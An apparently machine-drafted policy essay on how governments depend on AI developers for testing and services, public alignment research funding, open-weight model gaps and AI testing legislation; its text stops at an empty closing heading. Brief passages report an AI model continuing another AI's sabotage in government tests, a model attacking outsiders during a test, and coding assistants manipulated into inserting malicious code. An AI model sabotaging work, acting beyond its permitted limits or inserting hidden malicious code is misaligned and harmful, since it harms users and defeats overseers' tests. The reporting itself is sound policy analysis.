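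After the president's order in February 2026, the State Department had to switch its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*. The switch caused some early problems, but the department had a working substitute. A general chatbot is about the easiest AI system to replace, because people read its answers and can rephrase a question when the answer is poor.

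Governments can save money by having agencies share vendor checks instead of repeating them. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, launched a platform called USAi so that federal employees could try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an agency signs one agreement instead of arranging a contract, security review and compliance checks for each vendor. This removes one of the stronger reasons for staying with a single company, though each agency still has to test the models on its own work.

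#### The rise and end of Redbox

Britain had an earlier tool of this kind called Redbox, an AI assistant that the government's Incubator for AI built for civil servants. They could give it documents and choose a GPT, Claude or Gemini model to summarise or redraft them. In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and DSIT, and was gaining about 150 a week.

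The tool's design made it easy to switch models. The incubator held one large account with the model providers, so individual users didn't need contracts or licences. It also added as few instructions of its own as possible, because detailed prompts had produced confusing answers in unusual cases. According to DSIT's official record of the tool, the incubator called the result "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models. Having so few instructions also left little to rewrite when a user chose a different model.

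The government still closed Redbox. *Insights*, the incubator's list of its publications, dates the announcement to October 2025, by which time more than 6,000 civil servants had used the tool. Ian Murray, the digital government minister, later wrote to a Commons committee to explain why Redbox and other pilots had been closed. Several had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

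That may have been good value, since a small public team would struggle to keep up with companies that improve their products every month. The US Air Force also ran its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, which more than 700,000 people across the military used during its development and pilot phase, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon then built GenAI.mil around commercial products. But a civil servant who moves from Redbox to a company's own assistant may lose the choice of models, because the company decides which ones to offer.

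The Department for Business and Trade kept its version of Redbox when the incubator retired the original code in December 2025. The department had got Redbox running in a month in 2024, with shared code and staff on loan from the incubator. Its version is now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes functions for particular jobs, such as checking advice before it goes to a minister. The department owns the software between its staff and the AI model, so it can adapt that software if it wants to change models, although specialised functions would need more testing than a plain chatbot.

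The government had planned to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when to build technology and when to buy it. Murray's letter said the government had paused this work to concentrate on renegotiating large contracts. Renegotiation can save money sooner, but a department can't judge how much changing suppliers would cost until it knows whether it will own any of this software.

### When all the vendors fail together

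Computer Weekly reported that ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office relied on US companies' models. That count doesn't show how important each tool is or how quickly the office could move it to another model. Spreading the ten tools across several American companies would make the office less vulnerable if one company failed, but it would leave the office just as exposed to decisions by the US government.

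Suppose a department has three vendors, and each has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the three risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 8,000 years. But suppose 2 percentage points of each vendor's 5% risk come from a single government order that would stop all three. The chance of losing all three is then about 2% a year, or once in 50 years. That is about 160 times as likely, even though each vendor is as reliable as before.

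Adding a fourth vendor helps much more if the order can't affect it, even if that vendor is unreliable. If the fourth vendor has to obey the same order as the others, the risk of losing all four stays at about 2% a year. If the order can't affect it, and it has a 20% chance of being unavailable, the department would lose all four about once in 250 years. A mediocre model that runs on the department's own computers could therefore protect the department better than another excellent American service.

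The order also makes the ministry's ten prepared workflows less valuable, because the second vendor helps only with the 3% risk that affects the main supplier alone. Losing those services would now have to cost more than £3.3 million, instead of £2 million, to justify the same premium.

**Jurisdiction.** The 2% is invented, and nobody can estimate the real figure well. After the American restrictions of June 2026, a Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. But older models stayed available, so the shared risk is probably lower for a department that summarises letters than for one that needs the newest model to defend a network.

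Redbox gave its users three companies' models, but the tool ran entirely on Amazon's cloud service. A failure there could have cut users off from all three models, even if each company's own systems were working. Many other public services have the same weakness. Nearly every public body in Britain depends on the largest American cloud companies, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). Buying a second AI model through the same cloud provider does not reduce a department's dependence on that provider.

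Google designs its own AI chips and many other developers use Nvidia's, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips for both. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would probably leave all the developers short of new computing capacity, and they might then raise prices or ration access at about the same time. Existing models could still run, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Britain has announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, but a new chip industry would take years to build.

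Introductory offers like Anthropic's $1 deal make it cheap to try several vendors, and a department could use that time to prepare a substitute. But if several companies bid below cost at first and hope to recover the money later, a strategy that Harrison's model allows for, the department could face several price rises at once.

Some critics think Britain already relies too heavily on a handful of foreign technology companies. Koopman (2026), in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, reports such a warning from the founder of the government's main website. A Commons committee called over-reliance on a few major providers an "unacceptable point of weakness" for public infrastructure, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report on making the UK* (2026). The danger is real, but whether it is unacceptable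 depends on the alternative, because a department that refused to use any American models for fear of losing them later would have to do without them from the start.

### Why safety testers need every developer

A department can replace one company's AI model with another's if the new model does the work well enough. It could switch from Claude to Gemini for summarising letters, for example. But AISI tests a model to find out what that particular model can do and how it behaves, so it can't test Gemini to find out whether Claude would help somebody attack a hospital.

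Even models from the same company can differ a lot. In AISI's sabotage tests, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes continued an earlier AI's sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.7 never did. A tester with access only to Opus 4.7 would have missed the problem.

The arithmetic also works in opposite directions for buyers and testers. A buyer with three vendors is in serious trouble only if it loses all three. A tester has a gap in its knowledge as soon as it loses one. If each developer has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a year, the risks are:

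| Number of developers | Buyer loses all of them, independent risks | Buyer loses all of them, with the shared order | Tester loses at least one, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

As more companies build frontier models, buyers have more possible substitutes, but a tester such as AISI needs access to more models. The public loses little if AISI can't test a weak model with few users, but if it can't test the model that is best at hacking, its results for all the others may give a false impression of safety.

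In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon was replacing Claude while Anthropic was promising the US government earlier access to its new models for testing. These decisions were compatible because the public was still using Claude, and government testers needed to know what it could do. For the same reason, testers have to study models that their own government might never buy, such as China's Kimi K3.

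Testing one company's model teaches AISI something about the others. It can reuse its methods, including its simulated company networks, and a new ability in one developer's model is a warning that competitors may soon have it too. In September 2026, when AISI had GPT-6 Astra but reportedly not Mythos 5.1, it could still learn how good a leading model had become at hacking. It couldn't learn whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, or whether Mythos 5.1 would attack outsiders during a test, as Mythos 5 had done in July. Access to some developers' models therefore helps with forecasts about AI in general, but much less with decisions about a particular model.

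Several partnerships can also make a tester more independent. If AISI worked with only one developer, a quarrel could leave its scientists with no unreleased models to study. With four or five, they would still have other models to study, so they would have less reason to soften a critical report. A refusal would also stand out more if the company's competitors had all agreed to testing. But the testers still couldn't study that company's model, which might be the one they most needed to see.

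Buying from several vendors can also help safety by making it easier for the government to act when a model proves flawed. Suppose AISI finds a serious flaw in a model that a ministry uses to process benefit claims. If the ministry has no substitute, switching the model off would delay payments to thousands of people, and ministers would be tempted to treat the flaw as minor. If the ministry has already tested a second model on the same claims, it can switch within days and wait for the first company to fix the flaw.

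## Can publicly funded research take the developers' place?

A government that worries about losing access to closed models could pay for safety research that doesn't need them. It can give grants to outside researchers, provide shared computers, or have a public body train its own model. These options work best together, because a researcher with only a grant still needs a model to study and a computer to run it on, and may end up asking a company for both.

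### Grants: the Alignment Project

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). It started with over £15 million, a lot for this field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment and oversight projects, spent about $12 million on them the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

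By February 2026, new backers had helped raise total funding to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000.

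The three projects that AISI describes in most detail don't test any company's product. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. With theirs, the solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results. A group of economists, including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, is studying rules and incentives for AI systems, whose designers can deliberately make them forget things. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

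LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the fund's advisory board. The advisory board's job is to guide the fund's direction, while the reviewers and the moderation board assessed proposals, so his seat doesn't show that he influenced his own organisation's grant. But in such a small field, conflicts of interest can arise even when no company is involved.

AISI announced the grants too recently for most of the projects to have finished. It promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August it thought it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*), though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Professors need more certain funding to hire doctoral students for four years.

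### Shared computers in the United States and Canada

Most university researchers can't afford the computing that large AI models need. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, started it as a two-year pilot in January 2024. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that federal agencies would contribute tens of millions of dollars and the private sector about as much. The programme didn't pay researchers, so they needed salaries from elsewhere.

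*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. That month NSF announced a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with $35 million over five years. The money pays for coordination, a web portal and user support, but agencies, universities and companies still have to provide the computing.

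Safety is only part of the programme, which also supports work on crop pests and cancer treatment. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR's computers to study AI coding assistants. The team found that an attacker could manipulate the assistants into inserting malicious code into output that looked normal. Another project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, will let researchers study what happens inside large language models as they run.

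Canada is planning a single large supercomputer. The government is offering C$890 million to whoever it selects to build it, Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers*. Researchers will share the computer with "innovative Canadian businesses", according to BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer*, so safety research will have to compete for time on it. Lockwood, who follows the programme on a personal website, writes that the government asked for statements of interest in February 2025 and invited full applications in April 2026. Applications closed on 1 June 2026, about sixteen months after the first call, and the government still had to choose a builder.

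### A public model: Apertus

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They also published the training data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Developers of open-weight models usually don't publish their training data, so researchers can do some studies with Apertus that they can't do with those models.

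CSCS provided more than 10 million GPU hours for the project (one GPU hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, gave the wider Swiss AI Initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, also contributed. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the larger model's main training run at around 6 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that run would cost $15 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

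In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which added the ability to understand images and audio. The team saved money by training the first version further instead of starting again. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that the main stages of this extra training took roughly 2 million GPU hours.

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026). Journalists in Basel use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradicted themselves. No foreign government can cut off these services by ordering an AI company to stop supplying them. But Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Testers can't use it to find out how well the newest Claude or Gemini models can hack.

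### What company contributions do to independence

Companies contribute to the Alignment Project, NAIRR and Apertus. Canada judges applicants to build its supercomputer partly on their ability to raise money beyond the government's share.

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its £27 million total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it, as do charities, venture capital firms and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives only OpenAI's share, so a reader can't tell how much of the total is public money.

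OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant didn't influence which projects were selected, and only let the fund support more proposals that had already been vetted. This is plausible, because OpenAI joined after AISI had built its selection process. Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from its launch, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them, though there is no evidence that they influenced the choices either.

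A shared fund gives some protection against this kind of influence. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest once factories no longer chose and paid them. The Alignment Project also separates funding from selection, since OpenAI provides money and AISI chooses the projects. But AISI still has a reason not to offend OpenAI, because the fund would lose enough money for about 12 average projects if the company left.

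Donations of computing can tie researchers to a company more closely than donations of cash. NVIDIA pledged $30 million to the NAIRR pilot, of which $24 million was computing on its own platform. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service. Researchers can spend those credits only with Microsoft, and may have to rewrite their software if they later move to another cloud. Government departments face the same difficulty in switching providers, on a larger scale.

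A donor can also influence which subjects researchers study. OpenAI offered NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, according to NSF. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, so a researcher who wanted to study Claude's safety would have had to get access another way.

Apertus depends on companies differently. It runs on NVIDIA chips, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) lists NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE among its authors' employers. The Swiss team might struggle to train another large model without these suppliers. But nobody can take back the model the team has already published, and anyone may use it for free, including commercially. This gives researchers more independence than credits that expire or access that a company can withdraw.

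### How small the public budgets are

Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI spent around $7 billion on computing in 2024. At that rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) would have paid for less than two days of OpenAI's computing. Canada's supercomputer money would have lasted about a month. NSF asked Congress for $655 million for all its AI work in 2027 (*FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*, 2026), which would have lasted about five weeks. Developers have increased their spending a great deal since 2024, so the difference is now larger.

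The comparison makes public research look weaker than it is, because OpenAI's total also covers answering customers' questions and training commercial products. Bergemann and Morris can work out how incentives affect an AI system without a data centre. Studying the inside of an existing model takes far less computing than training it.

Cost matters more if a government wants its own frontier model. Training one could cost a billion dollars, a figure mentioned by one of Wei's experts and almost 70 times the assumed cost of the main Apertus run. A rich country could afford this once, but it would soon need another model to keep up. The government's testers would also face a new conflict of interest, because they would be judging a product on which their own government had staked a billion dollars and its reputation.

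### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most publicly funded researchers will study models that others have trained. How much they can learn from open-weight models depends partly on how far these lag behind the best closed models, and estimates of that gap differ.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability, combining many tests | 4 months |
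| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI measured the four-month average gap on its own index, where it was about equal to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The higher figure for hacking comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months the institute had measured through most of 2025.

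How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on new problems. For safety research, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability, because governments worry more about a cyberattack on a hospital than about small differences in the quality of routine work.

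Narayan reported that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete doubles every five months. If open and closed models both improve at that rate, a lag of six or seven months means the best open-weight model can complete tasks only about 40% as long as the best closed model can (2^(−6.5/5) ≈ 0.41). This rough calculation leaves out closed models that developers haven't released.

### Which safety questions need a closed model?

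For many research questions, a six-month-old model is good enough. A three-year project that starts with the newest model will probably end with an old one, unless the researchers change models along the way. A method for detecting dishonesty also isn't very useful if it works only on models released this month.

Open-weight models can even be better for such work, because researchers can look inside them, change them and publish everything they did. With Apertus, they can also search the training data for the possible source of a strange behaviour, or compare copies from different stages of training to find out when it appeared. Researchers could not learn this by questioning a closed model.

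| Research question | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|
| How does a language model store and use information? | Yes, because researchers can read and change its internals |
| When in training did a behaviour appear? | Yes, if the developer also publishes copies from different stages, as with Apertus |
| Can a new training method make models more predictable? | Partly: researchers can test it on smaller models, but it may fail at frontier scale |
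| What could someone without special access do with a freely available model? | Yes, because this is the model the person would use |
| What will the next frontier model be able to do? | Partly: older models show a trend, but can't reveal a sudden jump |
| Do a company's safeguards stop people from misusing its model? | No, because the safeguards include classifiers and account bans that the company runs |
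| Is an unreleased model safe enough to release? | No, because another model may behave differently |

Researchers can also use open-weight models to study real dangers without asking a developer for early access. Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit the time between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. The model used Firefox security fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser.

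Independent testers can check safeguards on open-weight models too. The non-profit SaferAI gave an earlier model, GLM-5.2, offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could help with weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the developer can't fully fix the problem SaferAI found, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using the old version.

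OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. It says frontier companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that may not fit any company's plans. It concedes that the companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research. This division seems broadly right, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, since it leaves the study of OpenAI's most powerful models mainly to OpenAI. Outsiders can't do this research partly because the company decides who has access to those models.

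### What public research does well

Public money can pay for work that no company would profit from. For example, a company that has spent billions on today's kind of model has little reason to pay a researcher to try to prove that no amount of extra training will make such models reliably honest. A public funder has more reason to, because the result would help governments decide what to allow. The Alignment Project covers projects in subjects such as cryptography and game theory. These may take years to produce anything a company can use, and many will probably fail.

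Publicly funded researchers can also usually publish more freely than developers. The Apertus team published its data, methods and early failures, including problems with storage and the connections between chips. Another country could use this information to build its own model more cheaply. A developer would normally keep such lessons secret because they would help its competitors.

These programmes also train people. NSF says NAIRR supported 6,000 students in its first two years. Most won't become safety researchers, but AISI needs recruits who can run large models, and it hires some of its senior staff from the companies it tests. More university-trained specialists would reduce its reliance on people with ties to those companies. But the companies can hire the same graduates, and they pay more, so a country may have to train several people to keep one in public service. The others may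 still make the companies' products safer.

### What can go wrong with public research

Governments can be slow. Canada took sixteen months to go from its first call to a closing date for applications, and in that time AI developers released several generations of models. A government that plans a computer to match the current frontier will probably receive one that is several years behind. Researchers could still use it to run many smaller experiments.

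Public research also depends on politicians, even when it doesn't need a company's permission. In April 2025 NSF began canceling large numbers of grants after investigators from the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some funded research on detecting deepfakes and on other aspects of AI, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

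NSF's whole budget is uncertain as well. The president asked Congress for about $4 billion for 2027, less than half the $8.75 billion Congress provided the year before. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, which would still be a cut of 20%. The administration had recently removed the National Science Board, which helps oversee NSF. The administration has kept AI among the agency's highest priorities, but it mostly describes AI research as a source of discoveries and economic growth. Funding for research on AI's risks can therefore fall even while total spending on AI research grows.

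The Swiss arrangement looks more stable. The ETH Board allocated four years of funding and university researchers run the project, so a new minister would probably find it harder to stop than a programme inside a ministry, such as AISI's.

Even excellent research may not change what companies do. If Silverstein and Ganguli find a more predictable way to train models, a developer would have to test it at a much larger scale and might have to accept a slower or more expensive training run, which its competitors could refuse to do. The company may also distrust a result from a smaller model, sometimes with good reason. A public laboratory can publish the method, but only the developer can use it in its next closed model.

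Anthropic rebuilt a safeguard after seeing government testers' attacks work on its own system. Such a demonstration is usually more persuasive than a paper about somebody else's model. Partnerships are therefore one of the better ways to get public research into commercial products. For example, AISI could take a method that a university developed on Apertus, try it on an unreleased Claude model, and show Anthropic the results.

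### A substitute or a stronger hand?

Publicly funded researchers can take the developers' place in theoretical work, in much of the work on how models function, and in studying the dangers of models that anyone can download. They can't establish whether a particular closed model is safe before its release, with £27 million in funding or even C$890 million.

Public research improves a government's bargaining position because the government loses less if a developer refuses access. If a developer won't let AISI test a new model for hacking skills, and AISI has no other way to learn about such skills, it may accept almost any terms to get the company back. With skilled staff, its own computers and a good open-weight model, AISI can expect to study similar skills about half a year later. That is a serious delay, especially if criminals get hold of the closed model first, but it is much better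 than knowing nothing. AISI can then turn down a bad condition, such as letting the company block publication.

Good public research also gives developers a reason to cooperate. A company gains more from testers who bring new methods than from those who can only repeat its own checks. AISI's simulated networks and Inspect software already make it a more useful partner, and the projects it funds may give it other tools companies lack.

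This advantage has limits. If the White House blocks access, better tests may not persuade it to reverse the decision. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models, and researchers who rely on open-weight models would then fall further behind the frontier. Apertus would remain available, but it is far from the frontier. A government that wants lasting independence therefore has to keep funding its own researchers and computers even when companies cooperate and free models are plentiful, although that is when a finance ministry is most likely to question the spending.

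## Which rules could keep the benefits and limit the dependence?

A government with good public research loses less when a developer refuses. A law could go further and forbid the refusal, as one in the European Union already does. Governments could also adopt less burdensome rules that protect testers' findings or help a department leave its supplier.

### The European Union's right to test

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained formal power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The developers' obligations had begun a year earlier.

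Under its new powers, the EU AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91 of the AI Act) and evaluate the model itself (Article 92). If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

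Article 92 most directly addresses governments' dependence on developers for access to their models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can ask for access through an API, the connection software uses to send requests to a model, or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test the model. The request for access must give reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

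Article 92 gives the office a power to investigate, whereas AISI tries to test each important model as it arrives. The article doesn't entitle the office to a model before release. It doesn't mention versions without safeguards either, so a developer could argue that the ordinary product is enough. The Commission has to settle the details in further legislation.

The European Commission also prefers to persuade developers first, and calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with them the first tool of choice. It said before August that this would not change, and that it would use its powers where the dialogues were not sufficient. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials should learn of these models before they launch.

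The biggest drawback is the need for qualified staff. Christoph reported in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small and that even fewer independent evaluators were qualified to help. The office may also be too slow for a tester who needs access to a model before launch. Under the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened a formal case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

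### Powers for AISI and CAISSI

Britain would need new legislation to give AISI a right to see models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The clause that the government tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might partly meet this need. Parliament would also have to decide who should hold the power. Developers may be less frank with AISI's scientists if those scientists can also recommend a fine. Parliament could therefore give the power to a regulator and let AISI run the tests, much as the European Commission can appoint outside experts.

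A British law would probably be weaker than the European one, because a developer that disliked the terms would lose less by launching late in the smaller market. The British law also couldn't override an American export order like the one in June 2026.

In the United States, CAISI lacks the power to require access to models, and nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to consider its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked it in June, and that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. Congress could require officials to respond to the findings in writing before they block or clear a model, which would cost very little.

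The Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators from both parties revived in February 2026, would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would raise the centre's budget to $20 million. It would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study what extra authority the centre should have (House Science Committee, 2026).

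House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have the centre license private auditors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one of these auditors. They would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Senator Mark Warner proposed compulsory testing in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model at least 21 days before release. That is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But the developer would hand over the model's parameters and the software to run it, so testers could examine its internals. No public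 agreement guarantees AISI or CAISI this much access.

Warner's penalty is weaker. A developer that broke the rule would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. Over a year, the minimum comes to $36.5 million, or about two days of OpenAI's computing bill in 2024. The developer would first get seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access, but withdrawal would come too late for an open-weight model.

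The politics may be changing. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, and in September he chose a voluntary accord instead, which he called morally binding. Six AI companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

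### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed that accord and two months later asked Congress for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can help build better AI, and a way to control the overall pace of development.

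According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary of the essay, government agencies or private testers they license would check frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The government could then block a release or even a training run inside the company. It would have to follow a defined procedure, which Amodei wants in order to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Anthropic had complained of such a decision in June.

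Amodei argues that testing should be compulsory because, if it is voluntary, a careful company loses time to a careless one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day and also called for limits, but Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement.

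David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but start-ups can't. He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

The argument that fixed costs weigh more on small developers is sound. Suppose testing and auditing a model cost $20 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but half for one that takes in $40 million. A revenue threshold solves much of the problem. If the requirement to test and audit applied only above $500 million, as in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, no developer would have to pay more than 4% of its revenue.

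However, a threshold based on revenue would miss a small company with a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Warner's bill instead covers any model that is very good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. That fits the danger better, but someone has to measure a model's abilities to know whether the law applies. Start-ups would avoid most of the cost if every model took a short, cheap first test and only the few that did alarmingly well needed a full evaluation.

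Sacks's charge also raises the question of Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A rule that slows every company may help the leader stay ahead.

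The accusation goes too far by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Nobody has adopted the plan, so no policy has yet shifted towards Anthropic's interests, and critics would also have to show that the public would be better off without outside testing. The plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's training runs, a power that a company seeking favours would be unlikely to propose. Still, Congress shouldn't copy its thresholds from a company's essay. It should get independent advice on where to set them and publish what the companies asked for.

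Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Product liability lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them. It spares start-ups the cost of routine tests and makes every developer think about accidents. But courts act after the harm, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The two approaches are compatible, and Amodei says that complying with safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

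### Choosing the auditor

Private auditors could do some of the work that governments don't have the staff to do. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, the audit reports may be no more reliable than those of Gujarat's pollution auditors.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for regular independent evaluation of frontier developers, on top of the tests and safety frameworks that California and New York already require them to publish. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would prevent "evaluator shopping". But the developer would still hire the evaluator. A law on AI audits could go further by copying Gujarat's central fund and repeat measurements. This would require a levy on developers and some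 duplicate testing.

The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside companies would work much as bank supervisors do. With access similar to an employee's, they could see how a model behaves in internal use. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to see its problems as the staff do. Rotating them regularly would reduce this risk, although each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

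### Equal terms for every developer

Under equal terms, every developer with a similarly capable model would face the same tests, deadlines and penalties. This would protect a cooperative company from losing time to its rivals, and would also protect a company that the government dislikes. Transformer describes the June decision to block Anthropic's models as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president.

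The EU applies the same law to every developer, but doesn't plan to watch them all equally closely. Christoph explains that companies that signed the EU's code of practice can expect more trust, while the others will face more requests for information. Meta is the best-known company that did not sign. Watching non-signatories more closely is a sensible way to use a small staff if signing predicts careful behaviour. The EU's AI Office should check that it does, or companies will get lighter supervision just for signing.

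Equal terms for open-weight and closed models still require different tests. Developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model after release, so it needs more checking beforehand. A closed model needs more checking after release, because its developer can change it without customers noticing.

### A right to publish

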